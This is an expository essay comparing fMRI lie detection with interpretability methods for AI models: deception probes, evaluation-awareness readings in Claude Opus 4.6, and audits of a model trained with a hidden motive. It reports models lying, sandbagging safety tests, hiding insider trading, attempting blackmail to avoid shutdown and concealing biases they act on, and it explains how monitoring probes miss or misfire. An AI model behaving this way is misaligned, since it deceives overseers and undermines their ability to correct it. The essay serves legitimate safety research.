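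Instructed lies also differ from real ones. Someone who lies on an experimenter's orders has permission, risks little, and never has to decide whether to lie. They do have to make an effort to keep the instruction in mind and hold back the true answer, and a brain region that responds to effort would become more active whether or not the effort came from lying. A practised liar may need little effort, and an honest person facing a criminal charge may put a lot of effort into choosing every word.

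In an experiment published in 2009, Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton studied lies that people chose to tell. They paid volunteers for correctly predicting coin flips, and in some rounds the volunteers kept their predictions to themselves and reported afterwards whether they had been right. Some claimed far more wins than luck could explain. These people showed extra activity in regions associated with self-control, both when they claimed a win and when they admitted a loss. Honest volunteers showed no such increase when they passed up a chance to cheat. The activity distinguished cheats from honest people, but the researchers could not label individual lies, because any single claimed win could have been a lucky guess.

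The method reached a federal court in *United States v. Semrau*. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist in Tennessee, was charged with defrauding public health insurance programmes and wanted to use brain scans as evidence that he had acted in good faith. Steven Laken, who ran a lie-detection company called Cephos, carried out two scans in one day. One suggested honest answers and the other deception, which Laken blamed on tiredness. He repeated that scan on another day with shorter questions, and this time it suggested honesty. He was prepared to testify that Semrau had been truthful overall, but could not say whether any particular answer was true.

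The trial court excluded the evidence, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2012. Nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory. The studies had covered people aged 18 to 50, and Semrau was 63. Laken had also acknowledged that the method classed truthful people as liars some 60 to 70% of the time. These objections concerned what the scans meant outside the experiments, so a sharper scanner would not have met them.

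### Probes trained on instructions

AI researchers have built lie detectors in much the same way. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Apollo team compared several kinds, including differences between averages and probes on SAE features, and that logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, did best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated conversations.

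Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the training labels came from instructions. The Apollo team supplied simple statements, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the", as the model's own answers. Each statement appeared once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The probe learned to predict the instruction from the activations. The team left out the last few tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't simply learn whether the statement was true.

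These labels are certain, but they record which instruction came before the text. The model told no lies during the probe's training, since the words were the same in both versions, so evidence that the probe detects deception has to come from other tests. The Apollo team tried it on a simulated trader who hid the use of inside information from a manager, and on a model that deliberately did badly in safety tests, among other cases. The AUROCs were above 0.96, and with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

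Part of that result came from a mistake in setting the threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and could reproduce the published figures only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The probe scores each response by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the threshold should be the value that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and used the value that 1% of tokens exceed. With the correct threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses in a role-playing test, down from 96%. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

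The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it also fell in new settings. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same instructions on Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, and tested it on ten collections of deceptive and honest responses. Its average AUROC was 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a collection in which a model tries to persuade someone of something false, but only 0.374 on one in which the model contradicts facts it knows under pressure from the situation. Guessing would give 0.5, so on that collection the probe tended to score the honest responses as more deceptive than the lies.

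To find out why, they trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training statements, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the layer for only 2.7%. In the same experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%. Noël's probes for evaluation awareness depended on wording in a similar way.

Choosing instructions to suit the kind of deception might help. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best of their specialised probes for each collection, the average AUROC rose to 0.797, but they used the test results to pick it, which inflates the figure. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Probes trained directly on part of a collection scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine cases out of ten. Gemma's activations therefore contain something that separates the two kinds of response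 within each collection, though it could be a quirk of how the collection was put together.

### Whether the labels are right

All these scores assume that the examples labelled deceptive really are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that researchers have enough correctly labelled examples. They define deception as deliberately trying to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some end. Labelling a response as deceptive in this sense requires knowing what the model believes and wants, which is what the detector is supposed to find out.

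A false statement may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any theory of what they think, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice might work the same way. The usual test for an animal is to change the situation and see whether it adapts. For example, a dog that whines to be let out might give up once its owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can test models this way too, but each behaviour needs a separate investigation.

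Many test scenarios also invite the model to play a part, and an actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience. The insider-trading test casts the model as a trading bot with an elaborate persona. In a scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the president whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied and described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

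Sometimes the instruction may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini was then very hard to persuade otherwise, whereas a single request to stop role-playing almost always ended the role-playing in MASK. If Gemini had taken the instruction as information about itself, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

A probe that gives the secret service agent a low score might therefore have missed a lie or correctly classified a performance. Without a settled label, its error rate on such examples has no clear meaning. The paper doesn't argue that models never deceive or that the probes can't work. It allows that a detector trained on simple cases might also work on serious ones, but testing that would require some serious cases with reliable labels.

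Cooney and colleagues tried to create an answer key by training 13 models, each based on one of two versions of Qwen, to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One kind, for example, believed that the user was a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning mentioned the belief. They also checked whether the belief affected new tasks, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on the newer Qwen used the gender they had been trained to believe in 78% of such tasks.

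The team then compared how well these trained lies could be detected with how well lies that the unmodified models told on instruction could be. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
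| Classifier that uses the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Apollo probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still ranked a random lie above a random honest answer three times out of four, but the threshold from ordinary chat no longer separated them. The probe also did badly when the researchers instructed an unmodified model to hide the user's gender, so the training didn't cause its failure. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the instructed model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, and seems to have lost accuracy because of the training.

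A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82. It had an unfair advantage over the probes, because the researchers had selected the cases by looking for the belief in that same reasoning. Cooney and colleagues describe the difficulty as circular. To prove that a model is lying, someone must first detect what it believes, so every verified lie is one that some method could already detect. The lies that worry people most, from a capable model that never writes down its plans, can't enter the test set this way.

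Asking the model doesn't supply the missing labels either, because its answers can be false. Researchers asked the standard Llama-3.3-70B, which nobody had given a secret goal, 22 questions, and it falsely claimed four times to have a hidden objective.

### When most alarms are false

If deception is rare, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 95% of deceptive responses and flags 1% of honest ones, roughly the rates the Apollo team first reported. Out of 100,000 responses, it catches 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

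The alarm is still strong evidence. It multiplies the odds of deception by 95, and brain imagers consider a Bayes factor of 10 strong. But the odds started at only 1 to 999. On a test set that is half deceptive, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, so a good result there is little evidence of how well it would work as a monitor.

Catching every deceptive response would raise the share of correct alarms only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 90% of the responses that both flagged would be deceptive. It is doubtful that their mistakes are unrelated if a story about a con artist sets off both.

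The rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. Nobody knows how often deployed models deceive people, and measuring it would require a reliable detector.

### From test data to real use

The false alarm rate can also change when a probe is used outside the laboratory. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this for probes at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers could get reliable labels because these probes detect what a user is asking for, not what a model intends. Cybersecurity experts labelled many of the short requests. Reliable labels make errors on new data much easier to recognise.

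The largest problem was prompt length. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They then hid harmful requests among large amounts of computer code. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

The averaging explains why. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains a 100-token harmful request that scores +5 per token, and every other token scores −1. The average is −0.9993, which is too close to a harmless prompt's −1 for any sensible threshold to separate them.

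A probe could instead look for the highest-scoring tokens, which a large amount of harmless code can't dilute. But a prompt of 900,000 tokens has 900,000 chances to produce a high score by accident, the same problem that made voxels in the dead salmon look active. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that averages the scores in each window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average.

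| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first probe also had a simpler design than the other two, so the rows differ in more than how the scores are combined. Still, anyone who tested only on short attacks would have thought the last two probes were about equally good.

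Because real attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack when they set their thresholds. They tolerated more false alarms on harmless security questions, such as how a famous data breach happened, and their selected probe flagged 6.7% of these questions. They also tried letting the probe settle the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

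Deception probes would face the same changes in length and subject matter, and developers would find it much harder to learn what had gone wrong.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

When nobody can label individual cases, researchers can still predict how a reading should differ between groups. A good anxiety questionnaire, for example, should give higher scores to people waiting for surgery than to people on holiday. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this approach to test whether an NLA can detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so.

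From each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens in the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then graded every description for signs that Claude thought it was being tested. The grader had to separate descriptions that referred to a test from ones that merely described an exam-like task. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if any of its 50 descriptions qualified. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. This shows that the grader read the descriptions correctly, but not that the descriptions were true, and NLAs often invent details.

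Their first prediction was that tests would produce more flags than real use. They compared 16 evaluations, seven of them for safety and nine for ability, with conversations from actual users and from Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic gave some of the rates in its announcement:

| Source of the transcripts | Transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark | 26% |
| Safety test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
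| Staff coding sessions in Claude Code | 4% |
| Conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

The 4% was two transcripts out of 50, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated that rate as roughly background noise. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten Claude never said it suspected a test. Claude voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, in which it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

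The second prediction concerned steering. The researchers derived a direction for evaluation awareness from contrasting prompts, much as Noël did. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction increased the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it reduced the share. They also looked at nine safety evaluations from an earlier audit, in which they had subtracted the direction but not added it. Six had almost no flags before steering. In the other three, flags became steadily rarer as the steering got stronger.

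To check the third prediction, they had Claude rewrite test questions to look like ordinary requests. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a chatty message from someone who had "just synthesized" a compound and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

### What the predicted differences support

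All three predictions held, so the flags evidently respond to something connected with testing. Random confabulation would not become rarer when someone rewrites a chemistry question. This is useful evidence for comparing two versions of an evaluation.

The percentages are much less informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a rate of 26% doesn't mean Claude was 26% sure of being in a test. The rule of flagging a transcript if at least one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test is also arbitrary. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test in one description out of 1,000, and its mistakes were independent, the rule would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5% of transcripts. Six such descriptions per 1,000 would be enough to produce a rate of 26%. Using 500 tokens per transcript instead of 50 would make both figures far higher, even though the model hadn't changed.

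The background rate is also uncertain, since two flags in 50 transcripts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. If the rate was 4% and also applied to SWE-bench, about 15% of the flagged SWE-bench transcripts would be false alarms, and we couldn't tell from the data which ones.

It is also unclear what state the flags track. Claude could believe that nobody will use its answer, or it could merely recognise that a question looks like an exam. Some of the flagged descriptions named the benchmark or its format, which fits either explanation. The two flagged coding sessions suggest a third explanation, that the flags may track testing as a topic, which comes up in a conversation about evaluations even when no test is taking place. Rewriting a question changes its format along with its realism, so it doesn't separate the explanations either. Noël's test examples had the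 same weakness.

The NLA might even supply the conclusion itself. The verbalizer started as a copy of Claude and can recognize benchmark questions. Given an activation that represents only a difficult chemistry question with four options, it could infer and report that the question is from a benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could in principle infer things that the activation doesn't contain, but they still prefer it to asking Claude afterwards whether the transcript was a test. Claude could then reread everything and reach a new conclusion, whereas the verbalizer has only one activation, which leaves less room for new inferences.

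The blackmail evaluation gives a rare chance to compare the readings with something Claude wrote, and the readings did poorly. Claude stated its suspicion that it was being tested in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. The researchers first attributed this to sampling, since a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss one remark in a response thousands of tokens long. But when they looked at tokens right next to such remarks, the descriptions didn't mention a test either. An unflagged transcript is therefore weak evidence that Claude suspected nothing.

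A better comparison would vary suspicion and topic separately. One group could contain real users discussing benchmarks, and another evaluations that look like everyday work but include one clear sign that they are artificial. A reading that tracks suspicion should be higher in the second group, and one that tracks the topic should be higher in the first.

### The same question through the Jacobian lens

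The J-lens has no verbalizer that could add its own inferences, so it offers a partly independent check. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a simple score, which is the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar".

The researchers first compared this score with NLA flags at about 94,000 points in Opus 4.6 transcripts where Claude was about to reply. The NLA method had flagged 198 of these points, or 0.2%. The score distinguished the flagged points from 594 others with an AUROC of 0.853.

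That is fairly good agreement for two such different methods, but not enough for one to replace the other. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the 198 flagged points (99) would also catch about 7% of the rest (around 6,500).

The J-lens score also passed the three tests that the NLA had passed. It rose and fell with steering on all six evaluations. Rewriting the questions lowered it on all 11 evaluations, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. Twelve of the 16 evaluations scored higher on average than the Claude Code sessions, and ten scored higher than ordinary Claude conversations. This agreement makes it less likely that the NLA's results came from its verbalizer alone. It doesn't help much in identifying the state the two methods detect, because both read the same model's activations on the same evaluations and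 would react to the same exam-like wording.

An intervention connected the readings to a model's behavior. The researchers put Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario, where words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early on. They removed the directions for these and related words, including "scenario", "mock" and "simulation", from the activations in the middle layers. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs without the change and in 13 runs with it.

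These words therefore seem to represent something that helps restrain the model in this scenario. The comparisons between groups could not have shown this. The researchers compared the altered model with an unaltered one, so some of the effect might come from disturbing the activations in general. Removing an equal number of unrelated words would help settle that. Suspicion of a test can't be the only restraint, because the model didn't attempt blackmail in the other 167 altered runs, and it often reasoned that blackmail would be wrong whatever the circumstances.

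## What complete access to a network leaves open

An AI researcher could reasonably object that most of fMRI's problems come from the scanner. It measures blood oxygen instead of neural activity and averages over hundreds of thousands of cells. Nobody can repeat a scan on exactly the same brain, because brains change. An activation is part of the computation itself, so lessons from a blurry, delayed proxy for neural activity may not apply.

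Chris Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every neuron's responses to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same neurons whenever they need more data. They know the strength of every connection, which even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would leave out. They can generate an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, which helps them tell whether it responds to a dog's whole head or only to an ear. They can also switch off any neuron, or rebuild part of a network by hand and splice it back in. Everyone can study the same network, so Olah and colleagues at other institutions all know one particular neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, as a car detector.

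This access can settle questions that a scanner couldn't, because it lets researchers trace a single answer more closely than any brain imager could. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. The graph showed that a feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the question and outweighed the calculator's result.

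If bad measurements caused all of fMRI's mistakes, researchers with perfect measurements could ignore those mistakes. Plain probes avoid the first inference, from a recorded signal to the underlying activity. To test whether complete access also makes the second inference reliable, researchers need a system that they can record completely and that someone already understands.

### A microprocessor with every transistor recorded

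*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, but it recorded everything, at about 1.5 gigabytes per second.

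Engineers can describe exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and has an arithmetic unit carry it out on numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders built from logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip to see whether any would lead towards this description.

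They began with lesions, forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. For another 200 it stopped two, and for another 186 it stopped only one. The chip has no part for Donkey Kong, although a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that some of those 186 were Donkey Kong transistors. The chip's transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and damage to one could stop a single game if, for example, only that game used a certain instruction while starting up. The games differ in their programs, which are stored in memory outside the chip.

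These interventions were perfectly controlled, and Donkey Kong couldn't start without those transistors. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the transistors were specific to that game.

Jonas and Kording also treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five they present had no direct role in setting it. The correlation probably arose because both the spikes and the brightness changed between stages of the game. Klein's probes for service in restaurant reviews had a similar problem when they responded to the food. With the transistors, the problem arose even though the recording had no noise.

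The other methods also found real patterns that explained little.

| Method | What it found | What it got wrong or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types", such as transistors that store data | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Averaging the activity in each area, roughly as fMRI does | Rhythms that differed between areas and looked like those in brains | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
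| Testing whether one area's past activity predicts another's | Some real influences, such as the effect of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall |
| Summarising all the activity as six patterns | Patterns that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip uses those signals to compute |

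The six patterns were the most successful result, but they depended on knowing how the system worked. Jonas and Kording chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared the patterns with 25 internal signals whose purpose they knew. Researchers who study a brain or a language model have no comparable set of known signals to check their patterns against.

### Whether the chip is a fair test

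Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, that the brain does much more in parallel, and that it evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. They still see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains, since the chip is smaller, has no noise and contains only one kind of part. The methods' failure on the chip was partly due to the choice of tasks. Jonas and Kording concede that their lesions would have revealed more if they had controlled the code, for instance by having the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation.

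In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Tyler Benster replied that they had left out an important kind of experiment: setting the inputs of a few transistors and observing the output. Doing that would soon reveal how the logic gates work, then a small circuit such as an adder, and eventually, with the wiring diagram, perhaps the whole design. AI researchers can do all of this to a network. Benster added that it would be much harder in a brain because nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether they form a neat hierarchy. Language models present a similar problem. Researchers know the layers and attention heads, but superposition spreads concepts across them, so the parts they can easily isolate may not be the ones they need to understand.

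Benster also describes an experiment in which damaging a brain had less clear-cut effects than damaging the chip. In 2018, Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly every neuron in young zebrafish as they swam against an apparent current, then destroyed small groups of neurons whose activity had tracked the swimming. The effects varied a lot, and damage to one area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. Language models respond to damage more like the fish than the chip. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features from Gemma, it still answered every question, and only some of the answers changed.

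Romain Brette rejects the comparison between brains and computers altogether. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, Brette argues that calling the brain programmable implies that some of its elements, such as the strengths of its connections, can act as a program and change arbitrarily to suit some goal. Brette asks who or what would change them. In a neural network, training does this by adjusting the weights to improve a score. The chip may therefore be a better stand-in for a network than for a brain, although nobody designed the network's internal parts.

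The chip experiment shows that these methods can fail even with complete data, but not how often they fail on networks. Neuroscientists have little evidence that their usual tools quickly find what they are looking for, so Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed testing the tools on artificial networks because they roughly resemble biological ones.

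Even when researchers can perform any intervention, they may not have time to perform all of them. The essay in The Transmitter cites a mathematical result that, in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Silencing every possible combination of 20 neurons would take about a million experiments, and 40 neurons would take about a trillion. Real networks may be much easier to understand than the worst case, but researchers can't assume that they have tried the interventions that matter.

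### Auditing a model with a planted motive

Another way to get a known answer is to train it into a language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, the same model in which the SAE revealed habits but no motive. Its training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score answers during training. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

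An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. In different runs it could talk to the model, read SAE features or NLA descriptions, or search the training data. The agent won only if its report established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that the model had odd habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until it matched their own grades on 22 reports.

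Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and found NLA descriptions that connected the chocolate to known biases in reward models.

That is a large improvement, but most of the audits still failed. If the audits were independent and each had a 12 to 15% chance of success, ten audits would include at least one success 72 to 80% of the time. Someone who didn't already know the answer would then have to recognise the one or two correct reports among the wrong ones.

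The NLA's advantage also depended on which training data the agent could search. When the agent could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented paper, it often found the paper almost immediately and the NLA didn't help. When it could search all the training data, it did worse because it concentrated on the later stages, and the NLA did help. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found.

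Two features of the set-up weaken the result as evidence about reading activations. The first is the choice of layer. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not the idea that connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

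The other is that the verbalizer, as a copy of the model under investigation, had already learned about the invented paper, although the NLA's own training data didn't include it. If the activation represented only chocolate in a recipe, the verbalizer might have supplied the connection to reward models from its weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out the model's latent knowledge. Whether that knowledge came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights might not matter to an auditor, but it does matter for judging whether the activation was read correctly. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish the two sources.

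Other audits of this kind have been less favourable to tools that read a model's internals. *AuditBench* (2026) tested tools on models with planted behaviours, allowing the investigating agent ten guesses about each model. On models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents and then been given supervised training not to confess it, five tools for reading internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On another group of models, nine of the 12 tools tested lowered the agent's success rate. The best results overall came from tools that helped the agent question the model from outside.

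An auditor's success also depends on the kind of behaviour planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical settings, and its auditing agent found racial biases more often than gender biases, and gender biases more often than age biases. When the agent could only question the models, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily each model mentioned its bias. A hidden motive that arose by accident might be spread through the network differently from one that came from a few thousand targeted documents. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

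### When several explanations fit

Planted answers at least let researchers check whether an explanation is right. Without them, the evidence may fit several explanations equally well. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues describe this as a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence singles out one explanation. They think it is a deeper problem than the false positives that random networks expose.

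They treat an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which researchers fit to data. Fitting it requires three choices:

1. the questions it should answer, such as what the network outputs on film reviews, or what it would output with one part switched off;
2. the kinds of explanation to consider, such as linear probes or small sub-networks (circuits);
3. a measure of how wrong an answer is.

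The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e predicts)

where D is the measure of error. For an ordinary probe, the questions are which label goes with each activation, the candidates are weighted sums, and D counts wrong classifications. Researchers are free to choose all three, but once they have chosen, which explanation has the lowest error is a fact about the network. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has it, apart from differences that don't matter, such as a rotation of the axes.

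Méloux and colleagues use this to separate four kinds of failure that people tend to lump together.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings | More data and standard statistical corrections |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation considered fits badly | Reporting the remaining error and considering other kinds of explanation |
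| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Fewer candidates or more informative questions |
| Mismatched claim | The measurement is about something other than the claim | Comparison with controls such as random networks |

Perfect recording removes only the estimation error that comes from a noisy instrument. A probe trained on a few hundred texts can still vary depending on which texts were sampled. Perfect recording also doesn't prevent claims that don't match the evidence, such as concluding that a network computes a concept because a probe can decode it.

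Non-identifiability has two sources, which need different remedies. One is having too little evidence to choose between explanations, which Méloux and colleagues call underspecification. For example, Klein's two scores both had perfect accuracy, although only one was unaffected by the food. Underspecification mainly affects methods that predict, such as probes and SAEs, and restricting the candidate explanations can reduce it. The other source is overdetermination, where the network itself has several causes that are each sufficient, such as the backup attention heads in GPT-2. Overdetermination mainly affects methods that intervene, and more data of the same kind won't resolve it.

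Their smallest example of overdetermination has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if either A or B is 1, so it always equals X. The possible explanations are that the network works through A, through B, through both or through neither. To test an explanation, a researcher sets the parts it leaves out to 0 and checks whether the output still equals X.

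The explanation with neither part fails because its output is always 0. The other three (A alone, B alone, and both) pass with no error. Preferring the simplest explanation would wrongly rule out "both", since the network contains both routes. It would also leave a tie between A and B, which no sensible preference could break because the two parts are interchangeable.

Forcing one part to 1 while X is 0 breaks the tie:

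| | Output when A is forced to 1 | Output when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The actual network | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation with A only | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation with B only | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation with both | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation with both parts matches the network. More questions can only rule out explanations that fit perfectly, so researchers can't solve the problem by asking fewer. If they hadn't forced either part to 1, the correct conclusion would have been that A alone, B alone or both together could explain the output.

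This example partly supports the full-access objection, because researchers can rarely intervene so cleanly in a brain. But the intervention was easy to choose because the network had two parts and the researchers had designed it. In a large network, the backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and Méloux and colleagues regard finding interventions that separate them as an open problem. When they searched toy networks exhaustively in earlier work, they found many incompatible circuits, even among those that were both accurate and as small as possible.

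### Is there one true explanation?

A realist would reply that a network runs one particular algorithm, whatever researchers find out about it. The microprocessor gives this view some support, because it had a definite design that the methods missed. Méloux and colleagues, who don't reject realism, reply that a realist who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, and so has even more reason to care about identifiability.

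A pragmatist judges an explanation only by whether it is useful. By that standard, the NLA did well in the audit whether or not its descriptions were literally true, because agents with an NLA found the motive more often than agents without one. Méloux and colleagues lean towards this view, but they point out that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline and a margin of error. A success rate of 12 to 15% would mean very little without the agents that had no NLA as a comparison.

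The pragmatic view works best when the competing explanations predict the same behaviour. A model might behave well in every evaluation because it disapproves of blackmail or because it suspects it is being tested. These explanations predict different behaviour in real situations, so a developer deciding whether to release the model has a practical need to know which is right.

### One network and many brains

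Brain imagers usually scan dozens of people and generalise to people who weren't in the study. AI researchers usually study one network, and every copy of it has the same weights. A probe that works on that network will therefore work on all its copies, at least for similar inputs. Lorne Semrau's lawyers had no such assurance that the lie-detection scan would work on him. But results from one network, however precise, may not hold for the company's next model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs seemed to carry over well between models fine-tuned from the same original, though they didn't study this carefully.

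Brains also share an anatomy. A comment on the forum post *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* notes that brain regions have somewhat consistent specialities, so researchers have a rough idea of what the neurons in a region are likely to be doing. This shared anatomy is why Neurosynth could combine coordinates from thousands of papers. Networks have no equivalent coordinates. If developers train the same architecture twice from different random starting weights, a neuron may detect cars in one network while the neuron in the same position in the other does something unrelated. A layer's depth gives a rough guide, but it is far too imprecise for building a similar database. Researchers therefore have to measure the selectivity of a direction or feature again in each new model.

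AI researchers can check readings against a model's training data, but brain imagers have no complete record of what a person has learned. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. They suggested that the model had decided the user was not a native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language, and they later found such examples. The descriptions had led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check outside the model, though this doesn't prove that every description was accurate.

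Developers can also train a model against a reading, which can break the link between the reading and the state it was meant to detect. Ordinary fMRI has no close parallel.
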